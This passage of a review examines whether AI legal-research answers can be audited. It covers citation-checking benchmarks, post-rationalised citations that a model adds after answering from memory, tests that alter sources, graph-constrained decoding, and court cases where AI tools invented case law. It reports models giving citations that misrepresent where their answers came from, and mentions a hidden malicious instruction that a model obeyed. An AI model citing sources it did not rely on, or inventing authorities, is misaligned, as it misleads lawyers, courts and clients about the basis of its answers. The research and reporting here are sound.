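Changing a page number is an imperfect substitute for a real error, since the new page may also support the statement. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each collection and agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the models' answers that were counted as mistakes may therefore have been correct.

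Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, let models search for the sources themselves. They inserted errors into excerpts from appeal briefs and added 300 model-written statements of holdings. With search tools, GPT-5 found 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, 95.2% of the altered quotations and 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error that the researchers had recorded. For Anthropic's Claude Code, using Opus 4.8, that figure was 76.1%, but it found 62.8% of the errors, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.

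Limited access to legal texts caused some of the problems. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which are often available only in commercial databases. The test also included 132 correct citations that were missing from the free database the models searched. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

### Agreement with lawyers

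Few studies compare automatic scores with a lawyer's judgement of the citations. In *AQuAECHR*, one expert in European human-rights law ranked four answers to each of 20 questions. Weidinger and colleagues compared these rankings with those from automatic measures, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.45 for citation faithfulness, measured with an entailment model. It was 0.02 for the correctness of the whole answer, measured with ROUGE-L, the word-sequence measure that Barron and colleagues also used.

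Weidinger and colleagues suggest that experts give more weight to authoritative sources and important claims, while the automatic measures weight every claim equally. Because the study used only one expert, it is unclear how much of the gap between the expert's judgments and the automatic measures comes from that person's preferences.

Other studies report high agreement, but their figures need careful interpretation. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a language model's grades matched human grades for 88.3% of answers to questions about statutes. The human graders were two of the researchers, who compared each answer with the official one. This is easier than deciding from the law alone whether a source supports a claim.

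*LEGAL-UQA* (2024), on constitutional questions in English and Urdu, shows why overall agreement can mislead. People accepted 1,067 of 1,116 answers, so a checker that accepted everything would have agreed with them 95.6% of the time but caught none of the 49 answers they rejected. The automatic judge agreed with them about 89% of the time and caught 37 of the 49.

Language models may agree less with human graders when the task requires legal reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and another language model's grades differed substantially from the human ones. The models' factual correctness averaged 72%, while the accuracy of their legal reasoning was below 40%. A checker that mostly verifies facts would miss many of the errors in reasoning.

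### How often legal answers have support

Weidinger and colleagues tested four models on *AQuAECHR*, a set of 1,116 questions with reference answers taken from the European Court of Human Rights' guides to its own case law. When three general-purpose models received passages before writing, the entailment model classified between 54% and 72% of their cited sentences as supported. The figure was only 15% to 17% for a fourth model, trained specially on legal text, apparently because that training had made it worse at following instructions.

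When the models wrote their answers first and a search program then cited the most similar passage for each sentence, the rate fell to about 4%. A similar passage often covers the right subject without justifying the sentence. Letting a model revise its answer to fit the passages raised the rate to 17–26%.

Elganayni and Saleh (2026), in *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, later tested two of the smaller models on the same questions. About 73% to 75% of cited sentences were supported with ordinary search, and 76% to 80% after a trained program reordered the passages. Both models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so stronger ones may do better. Magesh and colleagues' tests show that commercial products also cite sources that don't support their statements.

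An answer can be well supported by its sources and still be poor. With ordinary search, sources supported Mistral's cited sentences 75% of the time, but its answers covered only about 13% of the statements in the reference answers. One question concerned disclosure under Article 6, the right to a fair trial. Eight of the ten retrieved passages dealt with the media under Article 10, on freedom of expression, and the model explained the wrong doctrine, though each sentence in such an answer could match its source.

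### Small nodes and lost context

A graph can link each statement to a small piece of text, which makes checking faster. In the German graph, for example, a reader can follow a link to one subsection instead of reading the whole section. A graph could also store each of the 16 numbered paragraphs in *Smith v. South* as a node. If the New Mexico system had had to link every sentence to a paragraph, it would have found none for the sentence about the 1992 Act. A link to the first paragraph would have shown the reader that a court had approved the supposedly informal agreement.

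The same paragraphs can mislead when read out of context. The second paragraph mentions the order of June 8, 1949, but only the first explains what the court approved that day. The fifth makes the child's welfare the controlling consideration for custody, and a reader who saw only part of it could apply the rule to child support.

A developer can keep the link precise and show more text around it. For a statute, the system could display the parent section and any definitions and exceptions that the graph connects to it. An edge from section 1023 of the Thai code to section 1023/1 would let the system show the reader the good-faith exception. The extra text takes longer to read, and the system can find it only if someone has recorded the edge. It might also help automatic checkers, but Verma's test didn't measure by how much, because when a citation gave a page, the models received only that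 page.

Each node from an opinion also needs a label for its role, such as a party's allegation, the court's reasoning or a dissent. In paragraph 12 of *Smith v. South*, a dissenting judge, McGhee, asks whether the Washington decree has "spent its force". The heading that identifies the dissent comes two paragraphs earlier, so a reader who opened only the node for paragraph 12 could mistake McGhee's question for the court's.

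## Whether the model's answer depended on the cited source

A passage can fully support a statement without having influenced it. A model that links its answer about sick leave to section 50-17-3 may have taken its figure from that section, or it may have learned the figure in training and cited the section because it contained the same figure. A reader would see the same answer and the same link either way. Barron and colleagues claim to provide "traceable reasoning", but that claim holds only if the figure came from the section.

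An answer depends on a source if changing the source would have changed the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, make this part of their definition of a faithful citation. The system must have retrieved the document, and the document must both support the statement and have causally affected it. If a model answers from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree, they call the citation post-rationalised.

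### Citations added after the answer

Some systems post-rationalise by design, because a separate search adds the citations after the model has answered. Other systems have the model write citations as part of its answer, which at least makes a faithful citation possible. Wallat and colleagues tested one such model, Cohere's Command R+, on real users' questions, giving it five Wikipedia passages for each.

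After the model had answered, the researchers added a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and asked again. The phrase alone doesn't support the answer, so a model that cited passages for their content should have ignored it. Among the answers that repeated the original statement, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when it had been cited for something else. The paper's headline figure of "up to 57%" therefore describes one version of the test, not the share of all citations that are unfaithful.

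Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary. Citations moved like this in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on a set drawn from the web.

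The control also showed that such a test can easily mislead. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited elsewhere, and counted any citation of that passage, the rate was 79% to 90%. Without the planted words it was 100%, so the high rate was not evidence that the planted words led the model to cite the passage. They also tested three versions of the model that other developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, although the test could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points.

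These experiments show that a few shared words can shift a citation from one source to another. The answer did not necessarily come from memory, though, because the model may have read Ledger's name in the Ledger article both times. The problem could well be worse in law, where opinions quote one another and many passages share stock phrases.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a model. As a language model computes the next token, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on the same question, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's tendency to start a citation.

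Much of the effect came from matching names. If "Uganda" appeared in both the question and the document, early layers produced a signal that made a citation more likely. The activations at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most influential. Amplifying the parts involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this one small model on questions about single facts. The roles of other parts of a model may be harder to identify. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that components that promote the supplied text in one test can promote memory in another when the conflict between text and memory changes slightly.

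### Removing the source

A more direct way to measure dependence is to remove the source and see how much less likely the answer becomes:

drop = log *p*(answer | question, all passages) − log *p*(answer | question, all passages except the source)

Here *p* is the probability that the model generates the answer. If the answer has several tokens, *p* is the product of their probabilities.

Take the three-day limit for New Mexico's governor to return a bill, and suppose the search retrieves the clause of the state constitution that sets it. These are invented probabilities that two models will answer "three", with the drop in natural logarithms:

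| Model | All passages | Without the clause | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the limit in training | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Did not learn it | 0.98 | 0.07 | 2.64 |

Both models answer correctly when given the clause, but only the second needs it. Without the clause, the second model might answer "ten", the limit in the federal Constitution.

The measure fails if the input contains the same fact twice. Suppose the search also retrieves an opinion that quotes the clause. Removing either text leaves the other, so the probability might fall only from 0.98 to 0.97, even though the second model needed at least one of them to answer.

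*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem of duplicated facts by removing random combinations of sentences from the source text. Each sentence has an even chance of staying in, so two copies of a fact disappear together in about a quarter of the trials. The program records the probability of the original answer in each trial, then fits a formula that weights every sentence by its effect on that probability. Two copies of the same fact would each get roughly half the credit. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because only a few sentences had much effect.

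ContextCite is good at finding influential text. In tests on three sets of tasks with two small models, removing the sentences it ranked highest generally reduced the answer's probability at least as much as removing those chosen by other methods. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in a document and the model obeyed it, ContextCite ranked the instruction as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

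However, a small drop is ambiguous. The model that learned the three-day limit in training could have answered without the clause, but it may still have used the clause when it had it.

### Changing the provision

A harder test is to change the law in the model's input. The tester replaces "three days" with "five days" in every retrieved passage and asks the question again. If the model answers "five", its answer followed the edited text. If it still answers "three", the figure came from its training or from a copy of the original text that the tester missed.

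Altering the source can give a different result from removing it. A model might answer "three" with no text and "five" with the altered text. It did not need the source to answer "three", but its answer changes when the source changes, so it meets the definition of dependence. This kind of dependence is also what matters when a legislature amends a statute.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran the test on general-knowledge questions, using 800 questions for each model. They changed a number, usually a year, in all the retrieved passages and their titles. The table gives the share of answers that kept the original number, and how many of those carried a citation:

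| Model | Weights (billions) | Answers from memory | Of these, with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models cited sources about as often when they answered from memory as when they followed the text. But the researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so no citation could support an answer that gave it. The percentages exclude the roughly one in five cases where the answer contained neither the original number nor the one in the text.

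The results also depend on how the tester edits the text. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the new year was two to five years from the original, and 16.3% of the time when it was more than a century away. An implausible change evidently makes the model less likely to follow the text, so changing three days to five is a fairer test than changing them to 300.

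A tester who changes a figure in a source also has to find every other copy of it. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passage titles unchanged, and correcting this roughly halved the rates they measured. In a legal collection, the old figure might remain in a section heading or in an opinion that quotes the statute.

In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's answer included both the altered number and the one it had learned in training, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. This is more useful to a lawyer than a single number, because the conflict might come from an error in the graph or from a recent amendment.

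A model that has learned a fact may still answer from the text it is given. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims tested. When shown the altered text, it followed that text for 191 of these claims and kept the original number for the other 29, or 13%. It gave the original number for 3% of the 205 claims where it could not produce that number unaided.

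Since testers cannot alter every source behind every answer, Abbas and colleagues looked for a quicker way to identify answers from memory. They measured how often each method gave a higher warning score to an answer from memory than to one from the text. ContextCite, which works by removing passages, did so 50.7% of the time on the one model they tried it on, where chance is 50%. Removing a passage withdraws support from every possible answer, so it never puts the text in conflict with the model's memory.

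Checking whether the cited passage supported the answer did no better, averaging 51% across the models. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the problem itself, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This explanation holds for ordinary text, where the cited passage does support the answer. But their test used altered passages that contradicted the answer, and a good checker should have noticed the contradiction. The result may therefore reflect the checker they used more than support checks in general.

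The best methods, which compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact position of the disputed number, reached about 79%. Even at the best setting, fewer than half of the warnings were right. The signal mainly showed what the model had learned in training, which is not the same as what it used to answer.

### When memory and the law disagree

Models differ greatly in how often they follow a text that contradicts their memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments. In one from 2021, models answered from memory 47% of the time when researchers swapped a name in a passage. In another, from 2024, models followed the text 96% of the time when the false passage was fluent and coherent. In a third, reliance on memory was below 3.6% when models received 50 to 100 passages. A rate from one system is therefore weak evidence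 about another that retrieves a different amount of text.

A model may also have learned conflicting versions of the same legal provision, because its training text can contain several. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this intra-memory conflict and predicts it for facts that change over time.

Strong dependence on the source is not always desirable. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws repeal, correct or extend one another. They altered dates, exceptions and relationships in the accompanying documents. The instructions allowed models to ignore text that seemed misleading, but the models still tended to rely on false text that looked authoritative, and larger models did so more.

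This seems to conflict with the Qwen results, where larger models relied more on memory, but the tasks were different. A model is more likely to have learned the year of a famous event than the date on which one EU regulation replaced another, so it may have remembered less that contradicted the altered law. In either case, a model that follows its source closely will also repeat the graph's mistakes, including a wrong starting date for an amendment.

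Researchers can run the test without inventing false law by using real amendments. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses 312 questions about German statutes that had changed. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful then, but an amendment that August would have allowed it. If a model is given the earlier wording but still answers that the order was lawful, it has probably relied on its memory of the current law.

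Answers improved substantially when the researchers limited retrieval to versions of the law in force on the relevant date, while web search improved them inconsistently and favoured newer law. This suggests that many answers followed the version supplied, but a higher overall score doesn't show which ones.

A model may also fail to apply law it has learned. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil cases without giving them any documents. The models correctly identified whether a provision came from the 2021 Civil Code or an earlier statute 88% to 100% of the time. But when older law governed a case, they scored below 25% on choosing the right provisions and versions. A mild hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from about 13% to about 50%, so it already had much of the necessary knowledge.

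Training a model on more law can make it harder to determine where its answers come from. *LegalOne* (2026) describes training models to reproduce a provision's text from its number alone. If this training works, the model's memory will usually match the cited source, and only a provision whose text has changed will show which one the model used.

### Written reasoning and named authorities

Many models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, but this text is also model output and may omit what influenced the answer. In an early legal example, *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) reports that GPT-3, without any statute in its input, wrote step-by-step reasoning that cited a numbered provision of the American tax code. Even when it had the statute, it sometimes referred to the wrong part.

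*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) summarises more recent work. In one study of nine models, the answer researchers decoded from a model's internal state matched the answer in its written reasoning at only 61.9% of steps. In another, researchers altered the intermediate results in a model's reasoning, and the final answers often stayed the same. In a third, researchers changed the facts of American injury cases, and the models adjusted their explanations for moderately standard legal factors but not for the most standard ones.

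Sadhu and colleagues then tested legal authorities directly, using seven models with 8 to 70 billion weights. For example, a model received the facts of a human-rights case and had to decide whether the state had violated Article 8, on private and family life. It then received the same facts with a question about Article 3, on torture. The instructions required it to name the authority it relied on, and models named the right one in 67% to 100% of their answers. The verdict changed much less often:

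| Material | What the researchers swapped | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-rights and US Supreme Court cases | Treaty article or subject area | 30–77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Contractual obligation | 43–50% |
| Excerpts from US opinions | Name of a cited case | 0–22% |

In these figures, an unchanged verdict is sometimes correct, for example when a state has violated neither article. For the confidentiality agreements, the researchers also looked at the 12 cases out of 30 where the two correct answers differed. A model that answered every question correctly would have changed its verdict in all 12, but the models did so in only 50% to 67% of them.

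Some verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the cited authority. Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14% to 23% of verdicts in one set of human-rights cases. The samples were also small, usually 30 cases per model.

For the last row, the researchers replaced the name of a cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone. The low rate is not a fault, because the name does not change what the court decided and a careful lawyer would usually pick the same holding. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) uses a similar replacement to look for memorised cases. If a model does worse with artificial names and citations, its earlier success probably came partly from recognising the case.

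For the treaty articles, the experiment varied the question but kept the law the same. A closer test of whether the answer depended on the source would keep asking about Article 8 while changing the article's wording. Barron and colleagues report no such test for New Mexico law, so there is no measure of how often their system's answers followed the retrieved text.

### Keeping the model to paths in the graph

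Developers can try to make the answer depend on the cited source by controlling how the model moves through the graph. *Graph Chain-of-Thought* (Jin, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the model four functions: searching for a node, reading a detail stored there, listing the node's neighbours and counting them. The model chooses a function, and after each result it decides what to do next.

One of their graphs has about 84 million nodes from CourtListener, a free collection of American court records. On 180 legal questions, GPT-4 judged 28% of the answers correct when the underlying model used the graph, 24% when the same model used text search, and 20% when it had no documents.

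Linhao Luo and colleagues proposed a more structured method, *Reasoning on Graphs*, in 2023. The model first plans a chain of relations, such as "cites" followed by "is corrected by". A program then finds paths in the graph that match the plan, and the model answers from those paths.

Their later method, graph-constrained decoding, restricts the model to valid paths as it writes. The program stores these paths as a tree of tokens. At each step, it sets the probability of any token that would leave the tree to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

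Suppose a model is writing a path that starts at *KRM v. Caviness*. For simplicity, treat each relation as a single token and use invented probabilities:

| Next relation | Model's probability | In the graph? | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overruled by | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| cites | 0.30 | Yes | 0.60 |
| is corrected by | 0.20 | Yes | 0.40 |

The restriction prevents the model from inventing an overruling. But if the program chooses the most likely option, it follows the "cites" link, perhaps to section 72-5-22, and misses the correction in *Walker v. United States*. Every step in the path is real, but the answer could still present the withdrawn livestock remark as good law.

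A log can record the path and even the probabilities, but it cannot record why the model ranked "cites" above "is corrected by", which depends on calculations involving billions of weights. The same limit applies to the functions in de Martim's design, whose log records which version the model requested but not why.

The restriction can also hide uncertainty. If the model gave invalid relations a total probability of 0.98, the program would rescale the remaining 0.02 to 1 and produce a path to which the model had given little probability. Because a language model still writes the final answer, that answer can also come from its training rather than from the path. A tester could check for this by removing or changing an edge on the path and asking the question again.

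### Whether it matters how the answer arose

A lawyer could reply that it does not matter whether the model's answer depended on the cited source. Courts assess a decision by whether its reasons justify it, and they do not usually ask what went on in the judge's mind. If section 50-17-3 supports the answer about sick leave, an employer can rely on the answer wherever the model got the figure.

This reply relies on a distinction that the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom set out in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). Discovery is how a judge arrives at a decision, and justification is how the judge shows that it is right. Some American judges and scholars had argued that judges decide by intuition and add the legal reasons later. Wasserstrom answered that this describes discovery and leaves open whether the reasons are good. A scientist might find a vaccine by drawing chemical formulas from a hat,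 but trials could still prove that it works.

American appeal courts follow a similar rule. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court called it settled that an appeal court must uphold a correct judgment even if the lower court gave a wrong reason.

The objection holds whenever a competent person checks the answer against the source. A citation added to justify an answer the model had already reached is then as useful as one the answer depended on, because the lawyer relies on the law and not on the model. But a developer who accepted this argument could no longer claim to trace the system's reasoning, only to supply a justification that people can check.

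Whether answers depend on their sources matters for predicting answers the system has not yet given. Suppose a legislature changes 50 figures in its statutes, and an editor updates the graph the same day. If every answer depends on its source, all 50 answers will change. If 8% come from the model's memory, as with one of the Qwen models, about four will stay the same, and each will link to a section that now contradicts it. Tests before the amendment would not have revealed the problem, because the model's memory and the source still agreed.

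Whether the answer depended on the cited source also matters for finding bias, especially where the law allows more than one outcome. Suppose a housing agency may excuse late rent for hardship and uses a model to recommend whom to excuse. The model could recommend excusing one tenant and refusing another in the same circumstances, and give a sound legal reason each time. Someone who read only one of the recommendations would find nothing wrong. Asking again with only the tenant's name changed could reveal that the name had affected the outcome.

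*Chenery* distinguishes a lower court's ruling on the law from a decision that the law leaves to an agency. A court can uphold the agency's decision only on the grounds the agency acted on, even if somebody later supplies a good reason for it.

Finally, whether an answer depends on its source matters when nobody checks the answer. An office that checks 50 randomly chosen answers out of 1,000 and finds them all correct can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the answers are wrong. That estimate holds only for the same kinds of question and while the law stays the same. If the office also knew that the answers followed their sources, an editor could correct a mistake in one section and expect every answer based on it to change. An answer from the model's memory would keep the mistake, even though its link would lead to the corrected text.

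## What it takes to audit an answer in legal practice

Every test described so far, from comparing a graph with the official gazette to changing a figure in a retrieved section, needs someone to carry it out. The last premise of the auditability claim is that someone can. In legal practice there are three likely candidates, and they need different records:

| Who checks | What they want to know | What they need |
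|---|---|---|
| The lawyer, before filing | Whether this answer is right | The exact passage, the text around it, its date and any later treatment |
| An opponent or judge, afterwards | Whether the filed statement is right and, if not, how the error got in | Sources they can open themselves, then the search log, the drafts and the name of whoever checked them |
| A regulator or researcher | How often the system is wrong, and why | Logs of many answers, including failed searches, with the versions of the graph and the model |

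### The lawyer who files the answer

A lawyer who reads the accrual rule in section 50-17-3 does not need to know which edges in the graph the program followed to find it. But as two American lawyers learned in 2026, a lawyer does need to know which checks the program skipped, such as searching for later cases or comparing a quotation with its source.

A lawyer defending State Farm against a homeowner whose house had burned used Irys, an AI tool made for legal work. According to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, seven case citations across eight of the insurer's filings led to no real case, and the homeowner's lawyers noticed. The State Farm lawyer told the court she had wrongly thought that Irys was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and "performed an internal cite check". A judge later imposed a penalty of $999.99. Law360's *State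 Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* points out that this is one cent below the amount that triggers a notice to the State Bar, which disciplines California's lawyers.

Irys offers a citation checker. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa found that Irys's current documentation describes case search and citation checking as separate functions, but it is unclear which of them the lawyer had or used. A developer could prevent the misunderstanding by listing beside each citation the checks the program has run and labelling everything else as unchecked.

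In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a Sixth Circuit appeal over a prison sentence, a lawyer's staff uploaded trial court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which drafted a brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The three citations that made the judges suspicious all referred to real authorities, but the quotations attached to them didn't appear in any of those sources. The brief also claimed that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a sentencing increase like the one in *Farris*, when the court had actually upheld it.

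This case is closer than State Farm's to what could go wrong with a knowledge graph. A link from the brief to *Washington* would have worked, because the opinion exists. A program could have found the invented quotations by searching the text for them. But a person would have had to read the opinion to catch the misstated holding. The true outcome appears a page or two before the page the brief cited. The judges wrote that citing real authorities "does not absolve" the lawyer. They removed him from the appeal and refused to pay him for it.

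### Whether links make people check

Defenders of traceable answers can reply that both lawyers failed to check sources, which the technology makes easier. People are more likely to open a passage that is one click away than to look for it in a library, and an answer without a source gives them nothing to open. Critics worry that a visible link reassures people who never click on it.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues tested how citations affect trust in a chatbot's answers to general questions. Participants read answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. They reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Participants who opened the citations trusted the answers less, but they chose whether to check, so distrust may have led them to check rather than the reverse. Unlike lawyers, they also had no professional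 duty to check.

The best evidence from legal work is a randomised trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Law students (127, according to Empirical Economics of AI's *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*) worked on six legal tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. The trial compared work done without AI with work done using Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, or o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering.

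The tools raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%. The reasoning model improved the depth of the students' analysis, and Vincent AI did not add hallucinations to their work. These results are encouraging for retrieval, but they describe only the finished work. The students may have checked Vincent's sources carefully, or Vincent may have made few errors. If careful checking explains the result, more errors could get through in a busy office, where people may check less than students do in an experiment.

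Schwarcz argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that what matters is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to buy a tool, but it doesn't show whether links to sources lead people to check the answers. To test that, researchers would have to plant errors in the answers, record which links people opened, and give a second group the same answers without links.

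The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* summarises later research by Schwarcz in which stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise their work, perhaps because of fatigue, time pressure or too much deference to the AI. This gives some reason for concern, but the finding applies to citations only by analogy because people were revising their own writing.

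### The cost of checking

Time pressure matters because checking uses up some of the time that the tool saves. If a tool saves *S* minutes on a document with *n* citations, and each citation takes *m* extra minutes to check, then:

net saving = *S* − *n* × *m*

Take a brief that would require six hours of work without AI and has 20 citations. If the lawyer took the whole productivity gain as time, a gain of 50% would cut the work to four hours and save 120 minutes. A gain of 130% would save about 203. The checking times in this table are invented, since none of these studies timed the checking of a citation:

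| What the lawyer has | Minutes per citation | Net saving at 50% gain | Net saving at 130% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the exact paragraph | 3 | 60 minutes | 143 minutes |
| Link to the whole opinion | 8 | −40 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Citation only | 12 | −120 minutes | −37 minutes |

On these figures, a precise link saves 100 minutes compared with a link to the whole opinion, and at the lower gain the tool saves time only if its links are precise. This is the strongest practical argument for small source nodes, even if the graph behind them adds little accuracy.

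The calculation overstates the extra time spent checking AI's answers in so far as it counts reading that a lawyer would have done without AI, and the students' times may already include some checking. However, it omits the time a lawyer needs to replace a bad citation and possibly rewrite the argument that relied on it.

The time needed to audit an answer depends on how many citations it contains as well as how long each takes to check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 drafting requests to each of eight generations of free ChatGPT models and collected more than 8,000 citations, about ten per draft. Newer models cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which can take longer to verify. GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, invented 6.57% of its citations. If that risk applied independently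 to each citation, about half of all ten-citation drafts would contain at least one invented citation (1 − 0.9343<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.49). A lawyer who found two or three citations genuine would therefore know little about the rest.

### The opponent and the judge

On April 21, 2026, a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue a case against a child. Her written reasons referred three times to *R v J*, a 2024 decision that does not exist. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) gives the dates. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later without catching the error. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) disclosed the reasons on October 7 to the child's lawyers, who found the error. By October 15 the prosecutor had signed a statement explaining it.

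The prosecutor said she had meant a 2009 case, *R v JTB*. The child's lawyers answered that the legal principles in her reasons could not be found there either. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that it made no difference, because they had already rejected the criticisms of the principles themselves. They assessed the justification for the decision without assessing how the prosecutor had reached it.

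The court did not explain where *R v J* came from. Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian's understanding that it came from an AI response during an internet search. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) says more cautiously that an AI summary "may have supplied the reference". If so, the setting probably made the citation more convincing, because such a summary appears on the same page as links to real websites, and a case name inside it can look like a search result. Trying to open the decision would have exposed the problem.

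An opponent needs access to the law to do this kind of checking. As Liu and colleagues point out, a database lookup is enough to find an invented case or a name that does not match its citation, but finding the other errors requires the text of the opinion, which may be behind a paywall. An American reader generally needs a commercial citator to learn whether a later court has overturned a case, although Hicks reports that the Free Law Project is building a free one.

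The New Mexico collection has an advantage here, because an opponent could open *Smith v. South* without a subscription and follow a citation to paragraph 12.

The search log usually stays with the lawyer who ran the search. This can be justified, since the queries may reveal a client's secrets. A judge who suspects an error can require the lawyer to disclose more. In *Farris*, the first clue was the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". The Sixth Circuit then ordered the lawyer to supply a copy of every authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis and to explain any discrepancies. He also had to state who wrote the briefs, whether they used generative AI, and how he had checked the citations.

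A graph's search log could have answered part of that order by listing the texts the program retrieved, but it could not have shown whether a lawyer read them. For that, an office needs a second record of who opened each source, when, and what they concluded. Without one, working out what happened can be laborious. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a California appeal court decided to appoint a judge to investigate how AI errors had entered four criminal cases.

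Good records of how a brief was prepared do not excuse errors in it. A lawyer accused of using AI to invent quotations gave the California Court of Appeal (2025) extracts from his Westlaw history, chat logs with his staff, and a table of what most of the cited authorities contained. The court still ordered him to pay $7,500. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) quotes the court's reasoning that whoever signs a brief "is responsible for the content", whether or not AI wrote it.

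### The regulator and the researcher

By November 2026, courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI had invented, and more than 800 of them involved licensed lawyers. Hicks takes these figures from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. The database held 1,455 cases in mid-May, so it grew by more than a third in six months. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeal court, cited the database and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

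The total does not measure how often any tool is wrong. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and there is no matching count of filings in which lawyers used AI without a mistake. Some of the growth may come from judges checking filings more closely.

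Such a collection also cannot show who makes the most mistakes. In Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), people without lawyers account for 64% of the British entries and legal professionals for 18%. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns against reading these shares as error rates. The collection includes suspected and disputed cases.

To estimate an error rate, an auditor has to examine answers that nobody has complained about. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) tried something like this after an earlier extradition case, in which a barrister's document repeated two invented authorities from the CPS's own document. The court had both documents when it considered whether to let the appeal go ahead, but nobody noticed the errors then, according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. Managers then reviewed 78 cases handled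 by the same CPS lawyer and found no similar problems. Even if those cases were a random sample, up to about 4% of the lawyer's cases could still contain such errors, at 95% confidence. The review also covered only that lawyer's work, though other prosecutors may have used the same tool.

A graph with good logs would allow a more targeted review. If an editor discovers that the graph has the wrong starting date for an amendment, a program can search the logs for every answer that used that version of the provision, and the office can warn the people who received those answers. Nobody could compile a list of the affected answers for a model that answers from memory.

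The list would miss answers affected by a law that was absent from the graph. To find those, the auditor would have to add the law, rerun the old questions and see which answers changed. That requires keeping the questions, which again raises the problem of client confidentiality. An outside researcher would probably have to work with questions written for the purpose, or with logs from which the office had removed anything confidential.

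### What the rules require

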